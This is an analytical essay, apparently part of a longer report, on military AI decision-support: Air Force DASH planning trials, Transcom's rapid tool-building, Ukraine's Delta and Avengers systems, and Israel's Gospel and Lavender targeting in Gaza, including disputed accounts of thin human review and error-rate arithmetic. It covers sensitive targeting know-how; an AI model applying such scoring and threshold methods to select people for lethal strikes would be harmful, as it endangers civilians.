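The official release on DASH 2 described the software as being as accurate as people. A few days later, Claude was more cautious, saying that some of the software's plans would not work. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

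Both accounts can be true, because people make unusable plans too, and a tool with the same error rate as a human crew will produce more bad plans if it produces more plans. In one case described in the release, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90%. If 70% of plans were valid for both people and software, about one of the crew's three plans would be unusable, compared with three of the software's ten. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, of which about 90 would be unusable at the same rate.

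Extra options help only if someone has time to check them. If a crew had ten machine-made plans to check in the 16 minutes it used to spend writing three, it could look at each for about 95 seconds. With 300 plans, it would have about three seconds for each. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, says that the tools with the 6,000 options also ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. This makes the list manageable, but the crew then depends on the ranking, which needs to be tested separately.

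The published speeds also seem to disagree. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster than humans, based on plans made per second, including bad ones. The software took eight seconds to produce one batch and the humans took 16 minutes, which makes it 120 times faster by that measure. Collins reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said it was 16 times faster. His figure might include the time people spent considering the recommendations, which would make it the most useful of the three to a headquarters.

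Claude blamed the faults partly on the schedule, since two weeks left no time to build in every check. He told Breaking Defense that software for real use would take longer to write. The cloud problem shows what such checks require. A battle manager knows that cloud can defeat an infrared seeker, and a developer can turn that knowledge into a rule, but someone first has to notice that the rule is missing.

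### The best tool against people outside their speciality

The 48% result for people in DASH 3, against 97% for software, is weak evidence of how well experienced planners do on familiar work. Ohlund was cautious about the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare, while most of the participants had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material and work under heavy time pressure. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data, because security approval for new software might have taken months.

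The 97% is the score of the best tool in the trial, not the average, and the company that built it had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. Picking the winner after the trial overstates the software's ability, since one of several tools may do unusually well on a particular set of problems. But the company's preparation suggests that careful work on the data contributed to the best result, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would predict.

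*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The score therefore does not show that developers had solved the problem of cloudy weather, and a tool that did well could still choose the wrong seeker on a cloudy day.

Even a tool that is right 97% of the time needs checking. If its errors are independent, a batch of ten plans will contain at least one unusable plan about a quarter of the time. But a reviewer would find only about one bad plan in 33, and the experience with Patriot suggests that people easily stop checking a system that is usually right. Some DASH 3 operators came to trust the tools more within the two weeks. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave her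 a good starting point. Using the output this way is sensible as long as the staff still finish the work themselves.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. They also covered only one of the 13 steps his team identifies in producing a plan that a force can carry out. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommends starting with narrow tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him as saying that people can then keep "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. By that standard, AI was hard to use safely in DASH 3, because the planners had too little experience of the problems to recognise a wrong answer.

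The Air Force continued the trials in 2026. An experiment in May combined several tools, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed faster decisions, though the analysis was not finished. In the July trial, developers and operators worked on the same floor, and the companies' tools ran inside a government-owned program called an orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* says the orchestrator lets competing products run side by side and makes the Air Force less dependent on one supplier. The Air Force designed the process so that successful tools could move to classified networks.

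### Thirty-three tools in two weeks

Transcom had no time for a trial when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Its leaders moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its global operations center, where they sat beside uniformed staff for the first time. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes the arrangement, drawing on an interview with Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer. The specialists, who came from Transcom's own analysis center, had worked in another building, where requests might reach them by email. On the floor, they could watch the movement of forces and the Iranian counterattacks on the same screens as the staff.

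Operations staff brought problems to the developers, and Samuelson wanted a first version of each tool within 24 hours, just good enough to try. The staff then said what was wrong with it, and the developers revised it. In the first two weeks the team produced roughly 33 tools, including apps and dashboards.

Part of the speed came from Maven, which Transcom had adopted early. Maven already held much of the data and linked it to real things such as aircraft and airfields. It also gave the developers a secure place to work, so they probably did not need separate security approval for each small tool. Samuelson thought nothing else on the market was as powerful. However, Transcom's new tools depend on Palantir's platform, the kind of dependence that the Air Force's orchestrator is meant to avoid.

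All the figures for this work come from Samuelson, who had set the team its task. The Vanguard USA, a news site that summarised the interview, looked for an independent report of the 33 tools and found none. It also reports that he said about half are still in use, which would be 16 or 17 tools, some of which may be simple displays. Nobody has published the tools' error rates or compared them with the old way of working, as was done in DASH.

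### From diplomatic cables to the commander's morning summary

One early request came from Transcom's political adviser, who had to keep up with State Department cables. A cable might report that a country had closed its airspace to military flights or restricted the use of a base, which could force planners to change a route. But the relevant passages were scattered through hundreds of pages, most of which had nothing to do with transport.

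The team built a tool that collected the cables as they arrived, picked out those likely to affect Transcom and summarised them. It produced its own reports and also answered questions, so the adviser could start with a short list instead of every cable and ask for more about anything that looked important.

The team then applied the same tool to the data on aircraft movements and cargo that it had put into Maven. Each morning General Randall Reed, the head of Transcom, could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including the number of movements and how many had been late. Samuelson said that preparing this had previously taken four or five people several hours.

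The second use differs from the first in more than scale. Staff can check a count of late flights exactly against the records, but choosing which cables matter takes judgement, as does deciding which delays deserve the commander's attention. The political adviser can open a cable that looks odd and read it in full, whereas Reed sees a summary of thousands of details and is unlikely to notice that one is missing unless his staff already know about it.

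### Testing a summary for omissions

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than invented statements, because a reader who doubts a statement can look for it in the original cable, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. If the tool misses an overflight ban in the eighth paragraph of a cable about trade, the adviser will see a clear summary with no sign of a gap. User feedback is therefore a poor way to find omissions, although it improves a display quickly.

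Someone has to read a sample of the cables that the tool rejected. Suppose that 200 arrive in a day and the tool passes on 20. Reading 18 of the other 180, at three minutes each, takes just under an hour. If the tool has wrongly rejected ten important cables, the sample has about a one in three chance of including none of them. If the tool makes ten such errors every day, the chance of finding none in a week of daily checks is about one in 2,000. The check takes far less time than Samuelson says the daily summary saves, but it can't give a reliable answer within the 24 hours allowed for a first version.

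The political adviser is the best judge of which cables matter, but the tool is supposed to spare the adviser from reading them. A developer can draw the sample and record the results without knowing what an overflight restriction means for a planned route. Transcom therefore needs both of them for the test. Urgent requests will probably displace this work unless someone in charge gives the adviser or an assistant an hour a day for it. In published remarks, Samuelson describes gathering feedback but does not say who, if anyone, looks for omissions.

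### After the author leaves

A prototype succeeds if it helps someone with this week's problem. A tool that stays in use also has to work for people who did not ask for it, on data its author never saw. If the State Department changes the layout of its cables, or a unit starts recording departure times differently, the software may keep running but miss information, and readers could mistake its shorter summary for a sign of a quiet day.

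The developer who wrote the tool might recognise the problem at once, but may have returned to other work or left the command. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, the analysis centre employs both military analysts and civilian-style specialists such as data scientists. Uniformed staff usually change posts every few years. A successor needs to know which data the tool uses, what it is supposed to leave out and which faults have appeared. Writing that down for 33 tools would have slowed the first two weeks considerably. It is worth doing for the 16 or 17 tools that survived, though perhaps it was not for those that lasted only a few days.

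The team also used Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. Retraining could correct some of the decline in performance as conditions change. But retraining also changes the agents, so a test from March may be a poor guide to the version in use in November, and somebody has to repeat the test after each change.

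The staff who once compiled the morning summary by hand are another safeguard, but one that will weaken as they leave. They know roughly how many flights to expect and would probably question a strange total. Their replacements may never have done the work without the tool, so they may lack the intuition Cropsey wants to rely on.

Half the tools have dropped out of use, which is not necessarily a failure. One good reason to prototype is to try many ideas with little effort and discard the weak ones, and some tools may have solved problems that lasted only a week. But continued use doesn't prove that the remaining tools are accurate, because people also keep tools that are merely convenient.

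Retiring a tool is harder once other people depend on it. According to The Vanguard USA, data feeds built at Transcom appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander through shared links. If Transcom stopped maintaining a feed, the dashboard might go blank, which somebody would notice, or it might keep showing old figures, which could mislead the commander. One simple precaution would be to give every prototype an expiry date, after which it would stop working unless a named user asked to keep it and a named developer agreed to maintain it. Both would first have to find out who else was using its output.

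### Why logistics mistakes are easier to correct

Transcom's staff used tools that had been tested far less than Claude thought the Air Force's tools needed to be. Much of this risk was probably acceptable because of the work the tools did. Officials told DefenseScoop that a typical request to Transcom is to move something "from A to Z". If it doesn't arrive, the people at Z will complain, even if the summary in Maven is wrong. This gives Transcom a check from outside the software, which the reviewers of the Minab target did not have.

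Transport planners can also reroute aircraft when they discover a mistake, but a targeting cell that learns the truth about a building after a missile has hit it cannot undo the strike. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed says that the command never plans around "a single point of success". During the war it sent aircraft through other airfields and stored fuel in several places. If the summariser missed a new overflight ban, the planners might learn of it when the country refused permission, and the aircraft would take a longer route, adding hours and using more fuel.

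Some mistakes in logistics are just as hard to undo. Transcom also moves wounded troops, who may not survive a long delay. One of its new tools estimates future demand for munitions from past use. If the estimate is too low, the error won't show until a base begins to run out of interceptors, and replacements may be weeks away by sea. This tool needs much more testing than one that summarizes yesterday's flights, even though the same team could build a first version of either in a day.

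## Ukraine: developers and front-line units

Ukrainian developers build software at the request of the people who use it, as Transcom's do, but much of the Ukrainian software is used to find targets and direct attacks. Delta, the country's main battlefield-management system, puts drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one shared map. Volunteers started Delta, and a team inside the defence ministry now develops it. Companies train AI models on footage that passes through the system. Because the fighting is daily, developers soon find out when something has stopped working. But units that deal directly with their own suppliers also end up with equipment that can't share data, and a good fix may never reach brigades other than the one that asked for it.

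### From a volunteers' map to the common system

In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was experimenting with reconnaissance drones in the war against Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone, so the group built a digital map where members could mark targets for others to see. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports one of the founders as saying that NATO financed the work, but that the Ukrainian army resisted the system for years and kept using paper maps and radios.

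Inaccurate entries piled up on the early map because there was too little checking, and commanders could not tell which sightings were real. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that the developers then added information from about 350 surveillance cameras, satellites and reconnaissance operations. In January 2021 the military leadership disbanded the experimental unit developing Delta and scattered its specialists. Their commander, Colonel Marat Utyushev, resumed the work later that year as head of a new Innovation Centre, which still builds the system. Delta had only about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022, and it now has more than 200,000. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered every level of the armed forces to adopt it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* calls it the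 military's only operational tool for exchanging data.

Méheut and Konovalova watched an assault regiment use Delta in an underground command post in 2026. Software drew coloured frames on the live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map, and three attack drones took off within minutes. When the first drone missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

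Each marker has a history. An officer who clicked on a Russian howitzer could see when someone first spotted it, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. The next unit can avoid wasting a drone on a gun that no longer works. Someone still has to keep the history up to date, but drones pass over the front so often that a wrong entry is more likely to be corrected than the record of the Minab school was.

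### How an update reaches the front

The Innovation Centre's recognition software, Avengers, examines video inside Delta and marks the vehicles it finds. If Russian crews started covering their trucks with a new kind of netting and Avengers began to miss them, this would be drift that the enemy had caused on purpose.

The footage needed to repair the software already exists. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, and they collect many terabytes of video a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Most of the ministry's training data comes straight from Delta, so the developers do not have to ask each brigade for its recordings. But they still have to find the relevant footage, and the software leaves no alert for a truck it missed. An operator is most likely to notice the miss, by seeing a truck on the screen with no frame around it.

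People then have to label the footage by marking each truck and recording what it is. One developer of AI for the National Guard's drones told Euromaidan Press that preparing data, labelling it and training the model take the most time and money. In his experience, label quality matters far more than model quality. The ministry's collection holds about 5 million labelled frames. If each took 30 seconds, labelling them all would have taken about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people. An update for the new netting might need only 2,000 more frames, or about 17 hours of labelling at the same rate. Labellers will need help from soldiers, though, since netting that fools the software may fool them too. A drone crew may know that a truck was there because they saw it drive in.

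Engineers retrain the model on the new frames. The Innovation Centre does this for Avengers, and companies do it for the models in their own drones. Drone models are small enough to run on cheap chips with little computing power, and their size also makes them quick to retrain, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Another National Guard developer told Euromaidan Press that tracking a target at night with a thermal camera is a different problem from tracking it by day, and that each needs its own training and evaluation. Engineers should also test the new model on old footage, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

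A unit then has to try the new version. Brave1, the government's programme for new defence technology, runs a service called Test in Ukraine, through which foreign companies test products in near-combat conditions and hear directly from soldiers. Ukrainian companies have largely tested with units they already know. Serhii Zahriichuk, the Innovation Centre's technical director, told a NATO conference in November 2026 that the centre can release a new version in Delta without stopping the system, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (2026). A company that has improved a drone's model still has to get it onto the drones that units already own.

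The ministry's announcements do not give the length of a full cycle. The training can be short, since American companies retrained algorithms for the 18th Airborne Corps overnight in 2022. Noticing the problem, labelling the frames and testing the result probably take longer, and these steps need soldiers.

The Innovation Centre has made such updates before. Militarnyi's *AI Helps Ukrainian Defense Forces Track Thousands of Enemy Targets* reported in 2024 that the centre was training Avengers on new data to recognise tanks hidden in forests and armoured carriers on dirty roads. New equipment creates the same need for updates as new camouflage. A model that follows a small quadcopter 200 metres away is little use for spotting a distant Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

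Jamming calls for different repairs. If Russian jammers block a drone's frequencies, its maker has to change the radio, and more training images will not help. Developers can also make the drone less dependent on its radio link, commonly by having it steer itself for the last part of the flight after the operator selects a target. That drone needs its own recognition model, which the next change in camouflage may defeat. If a soldier reports only that "the drone missed," the engineers cannot tell whether to look at the radio or the model.

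### How much the software misses

The main figures for Avengers come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which built it. In 2024, the ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reported 12,000 automatic detections of vehicles and equipment a week. By August 2026, the software was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detecting 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

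By the developers' account, the software misses three in ten targets. The announcement does not include the test method or a separate figure for camouflaged targets, which the software probably misses more often. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many targets the video contains. If a truck is hidden so well that neither the software nor the labeller sees it, it isn't counted, so the 70% detection rate may well be too high for an enemy who hides carefully. Using several drones may not solve this, because netting that hides a truck from one will often hide it from the others.

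The ministry's figure also excludes false alerts. If the software raised one false alert per video stream, operators would have to dismiss more than 3,000 a day. The orange frames in the command post are a sensible precaution, because operators can see from them that the software can't distinguish friend from enemy.

Soldiers report large gains in speed from Delta as a whole. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and most of the gain could come from the shared map rather than from AI. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta inflicted heavy simulated losses on NATO formations. One of the Ukrainian officers partly credited AI for how fast they found vehicles.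 Russian troops would probably have been harder to find, because unlike the NATO troops they had spent three years learning to hide from drones.

By August 2026 Russian advances had almost stopped. That is much closer to a measure of effectiveness than any count of detections, but it is impossible to separate Delta's contribution from those of the drones, artillery and soldiers.

### Opening combat data to companies and allies

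At first, companies trained their models mainly on footage from their own work at the front or from social media. In some cases the military selected data for them and let them train their models in a protected environment. In 2026 the government made this a regular service.

In January, Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). More than 100 Ukrainian companies have used it, mostly to train drones that intercept other drones. Its footage covers different weather, times of day and sensors (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). This variety should make models trained on it less likely to fail when conditions change.

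In March the cabinet approved an experimental project to let partners train AI models on the ministry's data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). The Innovation Centre runs the project's platform, Avengers Labs. Britain became the platform's first foreign partner, and the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Denmark joined in November. Ukraine has also agreed to give Germany and Norway access to Delta itself.

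| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs | Delta for allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Cabinet decision in March 2026 | First foreign access planned for 2027 |
| What users get | A secure place to train and test models, mainly on aerial targets | Training on about 5 million labelled frames | The software, its source code and regular updates |
| Users | More than 100 Ukrainian companies | Ukrainian companies, Britain and Denmark | Germany first, with Norway also agreed |
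| Main safeguard | Controlled environment | No downloads; data anonymised and delayed | No Ukrainian operational data for Germany |

Companies that use Avengers Labs send their training code to the platform and never handle the footage. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that the platform follows American government security guidelines and that large firms audit it every year. Ukrainian applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, own no business in Russia, be under no sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. These conditions keep the data away from Russia, but they don't measure how good a company's models are.

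The safeguards also make the engineers' work harder. Delaying the footage protects soldiers who are still in the places it shows, but a company may receive the first pictures of a new kind of netting after Russian crews have moved on to something else. An engineer who can't look through the images a model got wrong will find it harder to work out why it failed. Ukraine's developers in the Innovation Centre are therefore likely to adapt faster than a British company using the same collection.

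Allies that use Ukraine's data would have further difficulty keeping their models accurate. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". British forces might use the resulting models against another enemy or on different terrain, and they have no daily combat footage of their own with which to detect a decline in accuracy.

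Ukraine gets practical benefits from these agreements. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that it is turning battlefield data into strategic leverage. Germany, for example, plans to support Delta's further development. The British declaration, however, creates no legal obligations, and both sides intend to begin with pilot projects.

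### What the close contact costs

The Ukrainian government has given nearly 700 military units their own budgets, so a unit can buy a drone directly from its maker and tell the engineers what is wrong with it. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, based on 2025 interviews with the armed forces, the ministry and its procurement agency, found that this brought equipment to the front faster and gave manufacturers better feedback. It also found that the public version of the government-backed marketplace listed more than 550 types of unmanned system, many of which could not exchange data with Delta.

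If a drone has no link to Delta, its sightings reach other units only when someone types them in or calls. The American army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta integrates "every single drone". Delta may have come closer to that since the 2025 order, but he probably overstated it, because units had bought so many types of drone that weren't connected to the system.

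Testing varies as much as the equipment, because nobody coordinates quality control for the equipment that units buy themselves. A small company may test its recognition model with one friendly brigade, on one stretch of front in one season. That brigade can truthfully report that the model works, and another brigade may then buy it for use in woods, where it fails.

Much of the contact between soldiers and manufacturers depends on personal connections. Units can't keep in touch with hundreds of companies while fighting, so they tend to stay with suppliers they know and may never hear of a better product. This also stops improvements from spreading. If one brigade's supplier solves the netting problem, a brigade that uses another supplier may go on missing trucks for months. The ministry may not be able to help, since it often doesn't know which systems units have bought or how well they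 work. Useful footage is also scattered across separate databases and units, where no other developer can train models on it.

### Would common standards slow the work?

Front-line units have good reason to distrust a central solution. In the traditional procurement system, a unit estimates its needs for the year and sends them to the General Staff. The defence ministry fits the combined list to its budget, and a procurement agency then holds a tender. This can take months, which is too long for a brigade facing new jamming, and the specification may be out of date by then. CSIS found that feedback on how the equipment performed almost never reached the manufacturer.

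Delta's history also supports the units' case. It had to compete for acceptance with another command system, Dzvin, which Utyushev thought relied on outdated requirements for updating information from the battlefield. He was defending his own project, but if the armed forces had settled on a single system in 2021, when they disbanded his unit, they might well have chosen the wrong one.

These examples are about buying equipment and choosing a whole system, so they are weaker evidence about standards for data. If every drone must report positions to Delta in the same format, its maker can still change the recognition model every week. Requiring the ministry to approve each new model would be much slower. Even a common format takes time to support, and a company with five engineers could have used that time to improve the drone. The work is usually worthwhile when a brigade's neighbours need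 its sightings.

The ministry has moved towards common rules for exchanging data while leaving units some choice of equipment. The 2025 order made Delta the shared channel, though soldiers still use other programs such as Kropyva, a mapping tool that first became popular with artillery units. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how Kropyva and Delta share data. For one class of small attack drone, the armed forces now specify the range, payload or endurance they need, and approved companies compete to meet those requirements with their own designs.

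Brave1 tries to replace some of the personal contacts that units use to find suppliers. Its online market lists more than 5,000 products that units can buy directly, so a brigade can find a supplier that none of its officers has met. But a longer list does not show which products work, and a busy unit may still choose a supplier it already knows.

The ministry also collects complaints from soldiers who don't know any developers. By July 2025 it had run 18 surveys through its Army+ phone app and received more than 370,000 responses. Some soldiers pointed out gaps in Delta's secure messaging, and the Innovation Centre improved it. At that time the ministry was planning a function that would let a soldier enter a drone's serial number, choose one of eight kinds of problem and send a short description straight to the manufacturer. If several brigades reported the same fault, the manufacturer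 could see that it was not one crew's mistake. A fixed list suits known faults better than new ones, so the written description may be the most useful part.

The Innovation Centre is developing Delta as an open platform where tools that one unit writes can spread to others. It has also started to move everyday work out of private chats. A new module for ordering supplies to front-line positions handled more than 10,000 deliveries, weighing almost 500 tonnes, in its first month and a half, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. The module is still a pilot, so developers have a chance to find faults before the whole army depends on it.

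Sharing Delta abroad will make it harder to keep one common version. In *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026), Zahriichuk said that partners would receive Ukraine's new features and could add their own. His team planned to open the code to Ukrainian companies by the end of 2026, then spend the following months testing it, including its security, before other countries received it. He expected early foreign users to try the system out rather than rely on it in operations. If Germany and Norway then adapt Delta to their own forces, someone will have to check that each Ukrainian update works with their changes, while Ukraine's developers will want to send updates at wartime speed.

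## Israel: in-house engineers and target recommendation in Gaza

The Israeli military builds much of its targeting software inside Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that intercepts communications. The developers serve in the same organisation as the analysts who use their software. One well-known system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Another, Lavender, by most accounts scores people on how likely they are to be militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used both in Gaza after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting around 240. Intelligence officers have told journalists that staff approved many of Lavender's suggestions with very little checking, which the IDF denies.

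### Engineers and analysts in one unit

*How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) describes Unit 8200 as the leader of the IDF's move to AI. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reports that the unit's commanders considered hiring a company such as Palantir to analyse intercepted material but chose to build their own software. The investigation draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

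Three officers from the unit's Data Analytics Center, two of them reservists, explain the benefits of developers working with linguists and analysts (G., G. and L., *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*). Commercial language software did not suit the material the unit intercepted, so its linguists spent thousands of hours labelling examples for new models. Because the developers belonged to the same unit, they and the linguists could agree on which data to collect and how to label it. Labelling then became part of the linguists' daily work, so the models could keep improving. An analyst could also give the software examples of objects linked to a known cell, receive similar ones and mark which ones were good. The 18th Airborne Corps needed contracts and regular exercises to get this kind of feedback.

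Reservists can further narrow the distance between users and engineers, because the same person may use a system in the army and build one at work. Rubin (2026), in *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war*, gives the example of Kela, which opened in 2024. Its employees had seen drones fail because of jamming and lost signals while serving as reservists, so at the office they built prototypes controlled through fibre-optic cable. This example concerns drones, not Gospel or Lavender.

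### What Gospel and Lavender are reported to do

Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst reviews each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a list called the target bank. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the targeting division can then send these targets to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive them through an app.

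*‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation of Gospel, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. He was comparing quiet years with a war, so his figures do not show how much of the increase came from the software. The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days after 7 October, or about 430 a day. At its 2021 rate, Gospel would have supplied only 3,500 of them.

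Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the system gave almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him.

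### Three accounts of the checks

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. The Guardian also published their account, but The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* points out that the Guardian used the same sources, so its report isn't independent confirmation. The Post did its own interviews, though some of its anonymous sources may be the same people. The fullest official reply is a statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026.

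| | +972 Magazine's sources | The Post's sources, in the NZ Herald | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A model that scores people from 1 to 100 | A model that gives a percentage score | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Time spent checking | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | From three minutes to five hours for recommended targets | No time given |
| Evidence required | For junior suspects, only that the target was a man | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, later one, sometimes none | Independent examination by an analyst and approval by an authorised officer |
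| Civilian deaths allowed | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior suspect | A much higher limit than in earlier wars | A separate assessment for every strike |

The IDF says that neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target, and that operational commanders, not analysts, approve strikes. Most of its reply describes rules, while the officers describe what they did during some weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if units ignored the rules or received permission to relax them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, since in both, software gathers the data and a person approves the result. The accounts differ on how much analysis took place between those two steps.

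The two sides' accounts of Lavender itself are harder to reconcile. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a recording of which +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described such a system. It found dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The lecture is good evidence that the unit scored people, because an officer gave it before the dispute began. He also said that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's account, but he spoke before the war, so the lecture can't show how carefully staff checked targets during it.

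The six officers also disagree with each other on some points. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. Others said the army began to accept Lavender's lists without further checks about two weeks into the war, and that the lists grew after that. Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such a system played in any particular attack.

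### How a score becomes a list

A score does not tell anyone whom to attack. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, and everyone above it goes on the list. In this invented example, a model scores the people of a city that contains 3,500 militants:

| Cut-off | People on the list | Militants | Others | Share of list that is wrong | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 2,550 |
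| 80 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% | 1,700 |
| 70 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 30% | 700 |

The model is the same in every row. As with the launcher detector's threshold, a lower cut-off finds more real targets but also produces more mistakes, and the names it adds are the least reliable on the list. Half of the 2,000 people added when the cut-off drops from 80 to 70 are wrongly listed. A commander who knows only that the list was 90% correct at 80 could badly misjudge the effect of lowering the cut-off.

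A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that this choice depended partly on demand. He said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets, and on days when too few people had high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold." If his account is right, the staff accepted weaker evidence because they had run out of stronger cases. A shortage of targets doesn't make the next person on the list more likely to be a militant, and it doesn't change the harm of killing someone who isn't one, which is C in the inequality from the first section.

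B. also said that the meaning of "Hamas operative" changed. When the army defined it broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers as targets. An engineer can measure how well a model finds members of a group but can't decide who belongs in the group that the army may attack.

### What a 10% error would mean

+972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% had a connection to Hamas. The IDF disputes the premise of both figures, saying that Lavender is not a list of people it may attack.

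If 10% of 37,000 entries were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The error rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. If the sample contained 300 names, for example, the true rate could reasonably lie between 6.6% and 13.4%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. These figures estimate how many people the system wrongly marked, not how many were killed, because the air force did not bomb everyone on the list.

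Even a 10% error rate may be too low for the longest list. +972 Magazine reports that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members. A list of 37,000 that was 90% correct would contain 33,300 militants, so even if Lavender had found every Hamas member, another 3,300 would have to come from Islamic Jihad. That is possible if the model missed hardly anyone or Israel's estimate was too low. But B.'s account suggests a simpler explanation. The list may have reached 37,000 when the army was using a lower cut-off or a broader definition than in the sample.

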